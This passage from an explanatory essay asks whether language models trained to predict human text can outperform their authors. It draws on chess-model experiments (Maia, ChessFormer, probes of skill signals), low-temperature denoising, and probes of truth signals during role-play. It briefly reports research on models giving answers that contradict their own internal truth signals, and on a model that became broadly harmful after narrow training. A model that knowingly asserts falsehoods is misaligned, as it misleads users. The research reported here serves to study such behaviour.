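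The first experiment has weaknesses too. The models had trained on billions of tokens, while the participants had to guess word fragments, which readers don't normally think about. The gap narrowed considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have predicted better because they store more general knowledge than a person, and that a model can predict text better than people and still plan poorly.

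People were nevertheless much better than GPT-2 at writing coherent text. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, down to details that don't affect coherence. So the experiments contradict the idea that prediction stops improving at human level. On a separate collection of text, three models of increasing size guessed 48%, 55% and 58% of tokens correctly. But much of the models' advantage could come from knowing rare names and habits of phrasing, which is very different from forecasting the results of an experiment.

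### How large the incentive is

An invented example gives a sense of how much the loss rewards rare skills. Suppose that one token in a million requires some difficult piece of reasoning, and that a model with the skill gives the right token a probability of nearly 100% instead of 10%. The penalty at that token falls by $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. (A bit is the unit of loss when the logarithm has base 2.) Averaged over all the text, the saving is

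$$\frac{3.3}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.0000033 \text{ bits per token},$$

or 3.3 millionths of a bit. The 6-billion-parameter model had an average loss of roughly 3.6 bits per token, so the skill would reduce it by about one part in a million. Nobody would notice the change in a graph of the loss.

Training may still find a skill that reduces the average loss only slightly. If one token in a million required the skill, a training text of a trillion tokens would contain a million of them, and a model without the skill would have a large loss on each. A million examples could be plenty if one method worked for all of them. But if each token needed a different insight, as unsolved problems in mathematics might, learning to predict one could help the model very little with the next.

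Rare skills also compete with common ones for a model's parameters. A slightly better sense of where writers put commas might save a thousandth of a bit on one token in a hundred. That would lower the average loss by 10 millionths of a bit, three times as much as the difficult reasoning. If both skills needed the same number of parameters and the model had room for only one, learning about commas would lower the loss more. A larger model has room for both, which fits the argument in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that larger models go on to master narrower and rarer abilities.

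In the earlier write-up, Shlegeris and his co-authors say that much of next-token prediction is guessing sentence structure and word choice, which they think is useless for most applications. They expect other tasks to teach useful abilities more efficiently from the same amount of data, but they think prediction is still the best place to start because text is so cheap to obtain. So the incentive to exceed human skill exists but is very diffuse, and how much a model improves because of it depends on the model's size and on how often the same skill is useful.

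### Limited computation for each token

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers before predicting the next one. Yudkowsky guesses that GPT-4 has something like 200 steps in which to predict a word that a person may have considered for an hour. He uses this to show how demanding the task is, but it is equally a reason to expect the model to fail, because a calculation that needs thousands of sequential steps won't fit into a few hundred, however much the right answer would reduce the loss.

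However, a transformer's later predictions can draw on the computation it did for earlier tokens, and training adjusts that earlier computation to make it more useful for them, as *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains. In a murder mystery, the model can therefore work on the clues over several hundred pages before it reaches the murderer's name, whereas it has almost no text in which to prepare when a line begins with 8051.

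Seeing the working also helps a model learn. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* cites research arguing that a model can learn some otherwise unlearnable multi-step tasks when the training text spells out each step. Human authors often leave the steps out. A published proof, for example, rarely includes the failed attempts that led to it, so a model has to predict the finished argument without seeing most of the work behind it.

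Limited computation can also push a model to learn more about the data than its source contained. Finzi and colleagues trained models to predict the state of a row of cells after many updates under another simple rule. Some models had to give the final row directly, while others could write out the rows in between. With less computation for training, the direct models did better, and they appeared to learn more and more patterns, such as shapes that move along the row and the results of their collisions. Above a certain amount of computation, the models that wrote out each row suddenly overtook the direct models, probably by learning the simple rule itself. Finzi and colleagues consider this outcome unusual. For natural data such as human text, they expect models to keep learning more structure as computation increases, at any scale developers are likely to reach.

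## Why a skilled predictor may still portray unskilled characters

Suppose training succeeded completely, and after every possible opening a model gave each next token exactly the probability it has in human writing. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

so a model that gets every factor right also gets every text right. Someone who sampled from it at a temperature of 1 would get text that no statistical test could tell apart from human writing. Brilliant proofs, spelling mistakes and bad medical advice would all turn up as often as they do when people write. Yudkowsky's point about how much skill such a model would need doesn't change this.

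### Foreseeing a blunder and playing it

Suppose a chess player can take a pawn with the queen, but the pawn is bait and taking it loses the queen. Of every 100 weak players who reach this position, 60 take the pawn and 40 make a safe move. A model that uses only the position and the player's rating minimizes its average penalty by giving the blunder a probability of 60%, which results in a log loss of about 0.67 nats.

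A better model also uses the earlier moves, which show how careful each player has been. It gives the blunder a 90% probability in half of the games and 30% in the other half, and both figures are accurate. Its average penalty falls to about 0.47. But if a move is sampled from each model in all 100 games, both will take the pawn about 60 times. The second model better predicts which players will blunder, but its characters blunder as often as the first model's.

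A model may need to understand a chess trap to predict who will fall into it, but strength at chess isn't enough. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict people's moves from the position and both players' ratings. Its first choice matched the human move 53% of the time on average. The best of the three Stockfish settings they tried matched only 40%, even though Stockfish is much stronger than those players.

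Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who knows a person well enough to predict their errors. She could play that person on stage, errors included, without being equally error-prone herself. Titotal, a commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, drew a less flattering conclusion from the same distinction between predictor and character. Titotal imagined an advanced GPT trained on every human chess game and no computer games. It would need a brilliant understanding of chess to predict the world champion Magnus Carlsen at his best, but it would be learning to play human chess, and the chess engine Stockfish would easily beat it.

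An actress playing a child who thinks 0.35 is larger than 0.4 knows the right answer, but a model playing the same child might not. Kulveit objected that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to emulate the process that caused it. The model could apply the child's false rule and never compare the numbers correctly. The child's answer would look the same either way, so researchers have to examine what happens inside the model to tell whether it also has the correct answer.

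### Reading a player's skill from a chess model

The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing an input. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, applied probes to small language models trained on 16 million human games from Lichess. The models learned to predict the next character in game transcripts such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". They were not given the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

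In the larger, 50-million-parameter model, a probe correctly identified a square's contents 99.6% of the time. Another probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same methods scored 74.7% and 69.3% on a network with random, untrained parameters, so much of the information comes from training, but some of the accuracy does not. Probes were most accurate for the board at the twelfth of the model's sixteen layers and for skill at the last. Karvonen hypothesizes that the model computes the board state and some candidate moves while separately estimating the player's skill, and that this estimate then influences which move it selects.

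To test whether the skill signal affects play, Karvonen averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. The resulting list of numbers can be added to the activations during a game or subtracted from them. The model then played 5,000 games in each condition against Stockfish at its weakest level, rated roughly 1300. The table gives the model's win rate, with a draw counting as half a win.

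| Start of the game | Unmodified model | Skill signal added | Skill signal subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The random openings are the most informative case. A game that begins with 20 random moves looks like a game between very bad players, and the skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. If the model was continuing them as bad players would, some of its poor play came from the character it was portraying rather than from a lack of ability. Adding the skill signal raised the model's win rate by a factor of 2.6 without further training, which supports this explanation.

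From the standard position, the same change added less than three percentage points. Karvonen suggests that the average player in the training games, rated 1690, was already stronger than the model, so the model had little unused ability to recover. The losses after subtraction are weaker evidence, because disturbing a network in almost any way can make it play worse. However, Karvonen checked that the modified models still made legal moves more than 98% of the time.

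Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, tested the actress comparison more directly with Maia-2, which lets the experimenter set the player's rating. They collected more than a million positions in which the model blunders at the lowest rating but finds the best move at higher ones, with nothing else changed. They also trained probes to detect 172 facts about the board, such as whether a piece on a given square has more attackers than defenders.

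The probes were right about 96% of the time, and the rating made almost no difference. Probes trained at the highest rating scored about 93% on activations from the lowest. So the activations still encoded the threat to a piece when the model chose a move that ignored it.

Jiao and colleagues next retrained only the model's output layer, which turns the final activations into a choice of move. They trained a separate copy of the layer for each of 71 board facts. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when they trained the layer only on activations from the highest rating, so the new layer hadn't merely learned to correct the low-rating activations. The retraining also hadn't made the layer better at choosing moves in general, since a layer trained on one fact usually did worse than the original on positions where the best move depended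 on a different fact.

So the novice's blunders in this model don't come from missing information about the threats. This is less surprising given Maia-2's design, because the network extracts features of the board before it uses the rating. The 172 facts describe only the current position, whereas many blunders come from failing to look several moves ahead. Tang and colleagues had already found that the model's overall evaluation of the position does vary with the rating, so Kulveit could still be right about the parts of chess that require judgement. Jiao and colleagues also say that their experiments don't establish the same mechanism in language models.

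### Answers that contradict a model's internal signals

Language models have no setting for skill rating, and answers to most questions are harder to score than chess moves. Researchers instead train probes to separate true statements from false ones, then check whether the probes still work when the model gives a wrong answer. The usual score is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

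Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The models could give Bob's wrong answer while their activations still indicated the right one. The best probe of those activations closed 89% of the gap in score between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. Because the researchers trained these errors in, the study doesn't show whether the same is true of mistakes that models learn from ordinary human text.

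TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which many people hold a false belief, comes closer to that case. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared two ways of using Qwen2-7B to judge answers to these questions. Asking the model whether an answer was true scored 0.48, while a measure taken from its activations scored 0.93. On three ordinary question sets, the two methods worked about equally well. The activation measure has an advantage where human authors share an error, as one would expect if the model repeats a popular mistake that it can internally tell from the truth. However, the best internal measures were trained on answers that people had labelled right or wrong, so they may partly detect what a popular myth sounds like. A method that used no labels scored only between 0.54 and 0.85.

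Role-play is a closer parallel to the actress. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had language models speak as ten historical people and five general types from various eras. One of the historical people was Darwin, who would have accepted that light travels through an invisible "aether". Describing the character in the prompt, or training the model on 300 answers in the character's voice, changed what the model said but had little effect on the truth probes. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones 1, the training raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05 in Llama 3.3 70B. When challenged, the character stood by those beliefs 14% of the time.

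Deeper training had a larger effect. Training a model on a written description of a character's outlook, and then on the character's reflections about itself, raised the false beliefs by 0.12 on the model's signal for truth. The character then defended those beliefs 62% of the time. Another model, which had become broadly harmful after narrow training on bad examples, shifted by 0.28 on falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities. So a character's errors can remain separate from the model's signal for truth, but further training can bring the two closer together.

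Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that conversation alone can sometimes change which answers a model represents as factual. They replayed role-play conversations to Google's Gemma 3, including one in which an AI talks about the spiritual power of chakras and finally describes itself as a god. They measured the model's representations with a probe trained on simple yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. As the conversation went on, the probe's readings on general science stayed roughly the same, but its readings on the topic of the conversation reversed, so that it classified false answers as factual. A science-fiction story that the prompt clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect.

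These results are hard to reconcile with those for Darwin, where the aether was also central to the role. The experiments used different models and different kinds of role-play, and took measurements at different points in the text, so it isn't clear which difference matters. Perhaps the comparison with an actress fits a short, clearly labelled performance better than a long conversation in which nothing marks the role as fiction. Or the Gemma probe may have been detecting something other than truth, such as which answer would fit the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues tried to rule out the simplest version of this explanation by including examples in which the user had asked for the opposite of every answer.

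Other work also makes it doubtful that any single signal for truth is reliable everywhere. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that results depend heavily on which layer the probe reads and on whether the prompt asks the model to judge correctness. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes which work on most tests score about 0.55 on some kinds of lie, including telling users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the kinds together does well, so a failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing.

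*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) suggests where such a signal might come from. It trained small models on invented arithmetic written by several artificial authors, each with their own beliefs about what the operations meant. When the truthful authors formed a recognisable group, probes could better predict whether a model's answer would be true. On this account, a truth signal may begin as a record of what reliable authors tend to write. A model could use that record to distinguish a character's mistake from the accepted answer, but the record wouldn't include anything that all the reliable authors had missed.

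### In order to predict a person, or by way of predicting one

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano commented on Yudkowsky's post the day it appeared in April 2023. He agreed that a GPT should eventually become much smarter than a human, but asked how a model does its most useful thinking. It might work something out and use the result to predict what a person would say, or it might predict the steps of the person's reasoning and reach the answer by following them.

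Christiano proposed comparing two ways of using a model to forecast a news story. The experimenter could ask the model directly for the outcome, or have it predict the step-by-step reasoning of a person forecasting the story and take that person's conclusion. The events would have to happen after the training data ends, so that the model couldn't have memorized them.

Christiano argued that if the simulated person forecasts better than the model does by direct prediction, then a significant part of the model's ability comes from predicting what people say. In that case, the model has copied useful steps from human reasoning, and they lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons that they do when people take them.

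If a model's direct forecasts were better than those it produced while simulating a human forecaster, that would suggest the model has picked up regularities that the simulated person doesn't use. Human forecasters may never have put these regularities into words, so a faithful imitation of their reasoning would leave them out. The gap between predictor and character would then be widest, because even a character trying its hardest to forecast well would ignore some of what the model had learned.

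Christiano thought direct prediction was already better than imitating human reasoning in some respects, because the model has tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack. For most economically valuable tasks, though, he expected imitation to be more useful. He thought a sufficiently advanced model would gain almost nothing from following the human steps beyond a little extra computation, but he expected AI to transform the world well before models reached that point. Kulveit was unsure whether GPT-4 had found its clever methods independently or absorbed them from human text, and guessed that it had done some of both.

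The extra computation also complicates the test. If a simulated person writes 500 words before answering, the network runs hundreds of additional times, which might help even if the reasoning were poor. The experimenter would need a third condition, with equally long text that contained no reasoning about the story. A base model would also be best, since post-training may have changed how a chatbot reasons.

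The model's ability and the character's have to be measured separately, and the character needs some intervention to show the model's ability. Karvonen added a skill signal, and Jiao and colleagues retrained the output layer. People who only use a model can lower the temperature or describe a more able speaker in the prompt.

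## Models that outperform everyone they learned from

Lowering the temperature can make a model better than every person it learned from. In an invented example, three chess players often reach the same position. Each finds the best move half the time and otherwise makes one particular blunder, which is different for each player. A model that has learned from equal numbers of their games, and can't distinguish the players, gives the best move a probability of 1/2 and each blunder 1/6.

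At a temperature of 1 the model finds the best move 50% of the time, no more often than the players do. At 0.5 the software squares each probability and rescales the results, so the share of the best move becomes

$$\frac{(1/2)^2}{(1/2)^2 + 3 \times (1/6)^2} = \frac{1/4}{1/3} = 75\%.$$

As the sampling temperature nears zero, the probability of the best move approaches 100%, even though nothing in the games marked any move as good. In this simplest form of denoising, the best move is the most likely because all three players make it, while the remaining probability is split among their different mistakes.

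Lowering the temperature makes play worse when people make the same mistake. Suppose each of the three players falls into the same trap 60% of the time and finds the best move the other 40%. The trap is then the most likely move, so a lower temperature makes the model choose it more often. The table gives the share of best moves in each case.

| Temperature | Three different blunders | One shared blunder |
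|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 96% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

At a temperature near zero, a model always plays the best move if that move is more common in its training data than any single alternative. If 20% of players find the best move and the other 80% are spread evenly over ten blunders, each blunder gets only 8%, so the model plays the best move. But a low temperature removes rare good moves along with rare bad ones. If one player in ten plays a winning sacrifice and the other nine all make the same sensible move, the model never plays the sacrifice.

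### What the theory requires

Proposition 1 showed that an equal mixture of authors, sampled at temperature 1, can't outscore the best of them. Zhang and colleagues then give three results about lower temperatures.

Proposition 2 concerns a version of the model that always gives its most likely answer. This version outscores every author if and only if the model outscores every author at and below some temperature between 0 and 1. The proof uses the fact that the model's expected score approaches this version's score as the temperature falls towards zero. If this version's score is higher than the best author's, the model must pass the best author before the temperature reaches zero.

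So the proposition doesn't promise that a low temperature helps, or say how low it must be. It reduces the matter to whether the most common answers are good enough, and in the case of the shared trap they aren't. (The paper's formula for temperature differs from the usual one, which gives the 75% above. Both formulas pick the likeliest answer near zero, and the proof needs nothing more.)

Proposition 3 applies this to a single author who makes random slips. With probability $\rho$ the author picks any of the $|\mathcal{Y}|$ possible answers at random, and otherwise gives the best one:

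$$f_\rho(y \mid x) = \frac{\rho}{|\mathcal{Y}|} + (1-\rho)\, f^*(y \mid x),$$

where $f^*$ is a perfect author. A player who moves at random nine times in ten, in a position with 30 legal moves, still makes the best move 13% of the time and each other move only 3% of the time. A model of that one player, at a low enough temperature, would therefore play better than the player does. Denoising doesn't need a crowd.

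In Proposition 4, each of several authors is perfect in one field and guesses at random in all the others. With four such chess players and again 30 legal moves, one player knows the best move in any position and the other three guess, so the best move gets $\frac{1}{4} + \frac{3}{4} \times \frac{1}{30} = 27.5\%$ of the probability and every other move gets 2.5%. If the test covers the four fields equally, each player scores 27.5% and the model scores 100% at a temperature near zero. The test has to cover at least two fields, because the specialist in a single field would get a perfect score on a test of that field alone, and the model could not beat it.

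Propositions 3 and 4 assume that mistakes are spread evenly over all possible answers, including absurd ones. Human mistakes are not spread this way, so the propositions prove that denoising can happen but do not establish how much of it to expect from human data.

Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as an implicit majority vote among the people a model learned from. The comparison is slightly loose, because the model averages their probabilities instead of counting one vote each. Suppose two players each find the best move 40% of the time and blunder the other 60%, each always making the same blunder but a different one from the other player. If both voted for the move they play most often, the best move would get no votes. Averaging gives the best move 40% and each blunder 30%.

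In a blog post, Zhang and colleagues tell a story that fits the mathematics better. Ben, who has never played chess, faces a 1400-rated opponent in an auditorium full of players rated 1000. Before each of his moves, everyone in the audience shouts a suggestion, and he plays the one he hears loudest. Each of them would blunder a few times in a game, but they rarely all blunder on the same move, so Ben plays better than any of them would alone.

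### Three chess models trained on weak players

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess. They started with about a billion games played between January and October 2023 and made three training sets, containing only players rated below 1000, below 1300 or below 1500. An average player on the site has a rating of about 1500. They call the resulting models ChessFormer 1000, ChessFormer 1300 and ChessFormer 1500. (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, describe a different chess model with nearly the same name.)

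Like Karvonen's models, these learned from bare game records, one character at a time. Nothing forced them to make legal moves, and a model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move after five attempts.

Each model played 100 games against Stockfish at each of three weakened settings, at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data, although ChessFormer 1000's rating is given elsewhere in the paper as nearer 1450. At higher temperatures the advantage disappeared, consistent with the theory. ChessFormer 1500 didn't surpass the players in its training data at any temperature.

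The researchers then looked at individual moves. They took 100 games ChessFormer 1000 had played at a temperature of 0.001 against the weakest Stockfish setting. In every position, they also sampled 100 moves from the model at a higher temperature, then used full-strength Stockfish to evaluate all the moves.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning after the move | Stockfish's best move | One of Stockfish's top three | One of Stockfish's top five |
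|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

The lowest temperature raises the chance of winning by an average of only about two percentage points per move, but the model made about 38 moves in a game. Lowering the temperature made little difference in most positions and raised the chance of winning by more than five points in a few. This is what one would expect if weak players usually choose reasonable moves and lose games through occasional blunders that differ from player to player. In one of the paper's examples, an opponent has pinned Black's rook to the queen, and every move but one loses a great deal of material. As the temperature falls, the model increasingly chooses that one move.

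Still, the denoised model misses Stockfish's first choice about 70% of the time. Some of those misses are harmless, since a position often has several moves of similar strength. But the model remains an average player, and many of its mistakes must come either from mistakes shared by the players it learned from or from something the network never learned.

### How far to trust the ratings

None of these games was against a person. Zhang and colleagues based the ratings on those of three Stockfish settings, which they had first rated on Lichess through several hundred games against three bots trained to imitate people. The weakest setting was rated 1552, plus or minus 45 points, and the other two were rated 1842 and 2142.

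Results against programs may not carry over to people. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network, for example, was rated almost 600 points higher against people than against programs. A weakened engine also doesn't play like a weak person. CSSLab (2020), a research group at the University of Toronto, compared human games with versions of Stockfish that could look only a few moves ahead. These versions matched the human move 35–40% of the time, and their play looked like ordinary Stockfish with noise added.

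The limit on the players' ratings is also inexact. Lichess keeps a separate rating for each speed of play, and a player's ratings can differ by more than a hundred points between speeds. People also make some mistakes because they are short of time, which never happens to the model, so a player rated 1000 might do better without a clock. These factors could explain part of ChessFormer 1300's lead of about 200 points, but they are much less likely to explain all of ChessFormer 1000's lead of 450 or more.

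An imperfectly trained network gives some probability to moves that no sensible player would make, including illegal ones. A low temperature removes these along with human mistakes, so the improvement between temperatures 1 and 0.001 cannot be attributed to removing human mistakes alone.

The experiment also departs from the theory, which assumes that every author might have answered every question. In chess, most positions after about the fifteenth move have occurred only once, so there are no votes from different players to combine. The model has to infer from similar positions what the players would have done. Zhang and colleagues support this by plotting the model's internal representations, which place similar positions near each other, but a plot can't show how accurate the inferred votes are.

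Second, the models choose characters, while the theory is about moves. Suppose that in some position 40% of players play e4, 25% play Nf3, 20% play Nc3, and 15% play d4. The most popular move is e4. But a model that always picks the most likely next character starts with "N", because the two knight moves share that letter and together make up 45% of play. It then plays Nf3, which is only the second most popular move.

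The two departures do not undermine the result, but they do mean that ChessFormer 1000's success does not quite confirm Proposition 2. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the experiment.

### Why the third model did not improve

Zhang and colleagues think ChessFormer 1500 failed because its training games were less diverse. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't play like a noisy version of one rated 2000. If so, the 1000-rated players' mistakes would be mostly random, while the 1500-rated players would lack knowledge that averaging can't supply.

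To check this, they measured how widely players' moves vary in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games from each training set. The measure is normalized entropy,

$$H(x) = \frac{-\sum_{y} f(y \mid x)\log_2 f(y \mid x)}{\log_2 |\mathcal{Y}|},$$

where $f(y \mid x)$ is the share of players who chose move $y$ in position $x$, and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of legal moves. It is 0 if everyone makes the same move and 1 if every legal move is equally popular. With 30 legal moves, the position with three different blunders scores 0.37 and the one with the shared trap scores 0.20. The average was highest for players below 1000 and lowest for players below 1500, as the explanation requires.

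However, the measure doesn't separate variety among mistakes from variety among good moves. Positions that occur more than 100 times come mostly from the opening, where several moves may be equally good. Better players also agree with each other more often, so almost any three sets of games ranked by skill would show the same order.

A rival explanation is that a network of this size could not play better than about 1500 from a bare game record. All three models ended up near that level, whatever their training data. Karvonen's 50-million-parameter model seems to have been weaker than the average player in its training data, who was rated 1690. Training a larger network on the games of the same players rated below 1500 would help decide between the explanations. If it outplayed them, that would suggest the smaller network's size, rather than the training games, had set the limit.

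### The Maia bots

The idea for the experiment came from Maia, a set of chess models that preceded Maia-2. CSSLab built nine of them using the design of AlphaZero, a program that had learned by playing against itself, but trained them on human games. Each Maia learned from 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band, and the bands ranged from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999.

In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, a post announcing the bots on Lichess, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues wrote that every version plays above the level of its training games. They compared playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose idiosyncratic mistakes average out. Zhang and colleagues say their main inspiration was seeing Maia 1100 reach a rating of about 1500.

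The bots' public ratings support the claim for the weakest version but not for the strongest. In May 2024 Lichess listed Maia 1100 at 1432 in blitz, 1513 in rapid, which is slower, and 1582 in classical, the slowest of the three. In June 2024 it listed Maia 1500 at 1662 in rapid. But in April 2026 it listed Maia 1900 at 1686 in blitz, more than 200 points below the ratings of the players it had learned from.

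A test on chess puzzles found even smaller differences. In *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, the blogger jk_182 gave three versions of Maia more than 20,000 puzzles from Lichess and calculated a rating for each from the results.

| | Training players | Rating on Lichess | Puzzle rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1100–1199 | 1432 (blitz), 1513 (rapid) | 1411 |
| Maia 1500 | 1500–1599 | 1662 (rapid) | 1434 |
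| Maia 1900 | 1900–1999 | 1686 (blitz) | 1435 |

For these ratings, a puzzle counted as solved if the first move was right. Counting only complete solutions lowered all three ratings by about 70 points and left them just as close together. In the test, each network chose its moves without searching ahead.

So models of players 800 points apart differ by about 250 points in blitz and by almost nothing on puzzles. Denoising would explain why the model of weak players is better than they are, but not why the model of strong players is worse. Strong players calculate several moves ahead, and a network that answers immediately may be unable to reproduce the results. The same limit could have held back ChessFormer 1500. Chess models trained by imitation can therefore play better or worse than the people they learned from, depending on whether those people's mistakes or the network's own limits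 matter more.

The Maia project also produced evidence on whether human mistakes cancel. Tang and colleagues found that every model they tried was worse at predicting bad moves than good ones, because good players tend to converge on the same moves while bad moves are more random. Denoising needs this pattern, but it doesn't hold for every mistake. When a player makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts the exact mistake more than 25% of the time. CSSLab points out that if weak play were good play with random blunders mixed in, nobody could train a model to capture the style of an 1100-rated player. The blunders are partly shared, and a low temperature doesn't remove a blunder that most players at a level would make. In an example from Anderson and colleagues, the Maias predict that people keep playing one tempting but wrong pawn move until they reach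 a rating of about 1500.

### Denoising in language

Zhang and colleagues also tried low temperatures on language models with between 163 million and 7 billion parameters. They used SQuAD 2.0, a test in which a model answers questions about Wikipedia passages. Lower temperatures gave better answers, which shows that sampling noise hurts a model's answers. But the researchers didn't compare the models with the people whose writing they learned from, so the result isn't evidence that a model outperformed those people.

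Abreu and colleagues made that comparison possible by inventing both the authors and the facts. They took a network of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had GPT-4o-mini replace the real names with made-up ones. The result contained about 25,000 people, places and things, and 54,500 facts connecting them, such as where a character called Glimmerhold died. These facts could not have appeared in any model's earlier training.

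Each simulated author believed some of the true facts and random errors in place of the rest. The researchers generated paragraphs of simple sentences stating each author's beliefs and trained GPT-2 further on them. They then tested the model on sentences with the last name missing. When 100 authors each knew only 20% of the facts, the model completed more than 80% of the sentences correctly at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single author.

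A result this large is possible because the errors were independent by design. On a typical question, about 20 of the 100 authors gave the right answer, and the other 80 gave many different wrong answers. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts often share misconceptions, so their errors are rarely independent.

The sentences also had a fixed form, which made the votes easy to count. In ordinary writing, people can phrase one answer in many ways. Suppose 60% of authors give the right answer but divide evenly among five phrasings that begin with different words, while the other 40% repeat the same false slogan. The first word of each correct phrasing then has a probability of 12%, compared with 40% for the first word of the slogan, so a model at a temperature near zero repeats the slogan. It would work better to draw many complete answers at a temperature of 1, group the ones that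 mean the same thing and take the largest group. Abreu and colleagues cite several studies in which this kind of voting improved a model's performance.

Denoising is also hard to repeat, because the first model's low-temperature output no longer contains the disagreement that the method depends on. If the first model always made the best move, a second model trained on that output has nothing to improve, and if it always fell into the trap, the second never sees the alternative. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) reports a similar loss in a small language model retrained on its own writing for ten generations. The variety of its writing collapsed when the experimenters kept only the samples to which the model gave the highest probability, but not when they kept a random half.

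### Authors who write about what they know

As the example of chemistry and law showed, skill selection can make a model outperform its authors without a lower temperature. This can happen even when the authors share their mistakes. Suppose one chess writer specializes in openings and another in endgames. Each is right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's, so each would score 70% on a test with equal numbers of questions from both. But each writes only about their own field, so a model that matches their writing exactly, sampled at a temperature of 1, is right 90% of the time in both fields and scores 20 points more than either writer.

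This doesn't contradict Proposition 1, which assumes that every author is equally likely to answer every question. Here the question determines which author the model imitates, and that author is always the better one.

The result would be the same even if the writers shared every misconception about their weaker fields, because they never write about those fields. However, the model can't exceed 90% in either field at this temperature.

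Abreu and colleagues tested selection by dividing their invented facts into 5,000 areas. Every author knew a small part of the whole, either 1% or 10%, and the researchers varied how strongly authors kept to the areas they knew. An author who was right about a proportion $s$ of an area wrote down each fact there with probability

$$p = \alpha s + (1 - \alpha).$$

When $\alpha$ is 1, authors write nothing about areas they know nothing about. At 0.8, they write down 20% of their beliefs about those areas, all of which are wrong, while they write down every fact in an area they know perfectly.

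With enough authors, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy even though each author knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Its accuracy rose consistently as $\alpha$ increased from 0.8 to 1. The experiment probably doesn't measure selection alone. The paper uses a temperature of 0 unless it states otherwise, and the authors' errors were again random replacements, so some of the improvement may have come from denoising. The example of the invented chess writers isolates selection better, but it is only a calculation.

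Abreu and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that lawyers comment on legal questions more often than other people do. Their experiments show what follows if this is true, but don't test whether it is true of the text companies use to train language models.

### Combining facts from different authors

In the last of the three experiments, no author knew the answer. One question asks which award the screenwriter of an invented film received. Like the question about the river that runs through the composer's birthplace, it takes two steps to answer, and in the test each step fell in a different author's area.

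Abreu and colleagues used a larger model this time, Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters. The training text contained no mistakes, since the aim was to see whether the model could combine correct facts. It consisted of 6 million paragraphs stating single facts and up to 80,000 examples of two-step facts. Each of those examples came from an author who knew both steps, so the examples showed the model what a two-step answer looks like. None of them gave away an answer in the test.

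The model learned nearly all the single facts but correctly answered only 34% of the two-step questions that crossed from one author to another. Guessing the most common answer of the right type, such as the most frequent award, scores 20%. Stating the single facts in more varied language raised the model's score to 37%, while varying the language of the two-step examples made no difference. Preliminary runs suggested that a larger model would not help much.

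The score passed 60% when the researchers trained the model to name the intermediate step, the screenwriter, before answering. Naming the screenwriter splits a question that no author could answer into two questions that were each within somebody's knowledge. Abreu and colleagues note that this reduces generalization to selection. The model evidently had both facts but often failed to connect them within a single prediction, which helps explain the poor result without the extra step.

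They offer an argument for why a model should learn to combine facts at all. A model could memorize every two-step example separately, which takes one entry per example. Or it could store only the single facts and look up two in a row, which takes one entry per fact plus some fixed cost for the procedure. If training favours the simpler solution, the model will learn to combine facts once

$$|D| \ge |F^{(1)}| + \kappa,$$

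where $|D|$ is the number of two-step examples, $|F^{(1)}|$ is the number of single facts and $\kappa$ is the fixed cost. The experiment had 80,000 examples and about 54,500 facts, so the condition held unless the fixed cost was large. Accuracy did rise steadily as the researchers added examples, but 34% is far from what a model that had fully learned the procedure would score. Real training seems to favour simple solutions less strongly than the argument assumes, or the procedure is more costly for a transformer than one extra lookup.

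### No test of discovery

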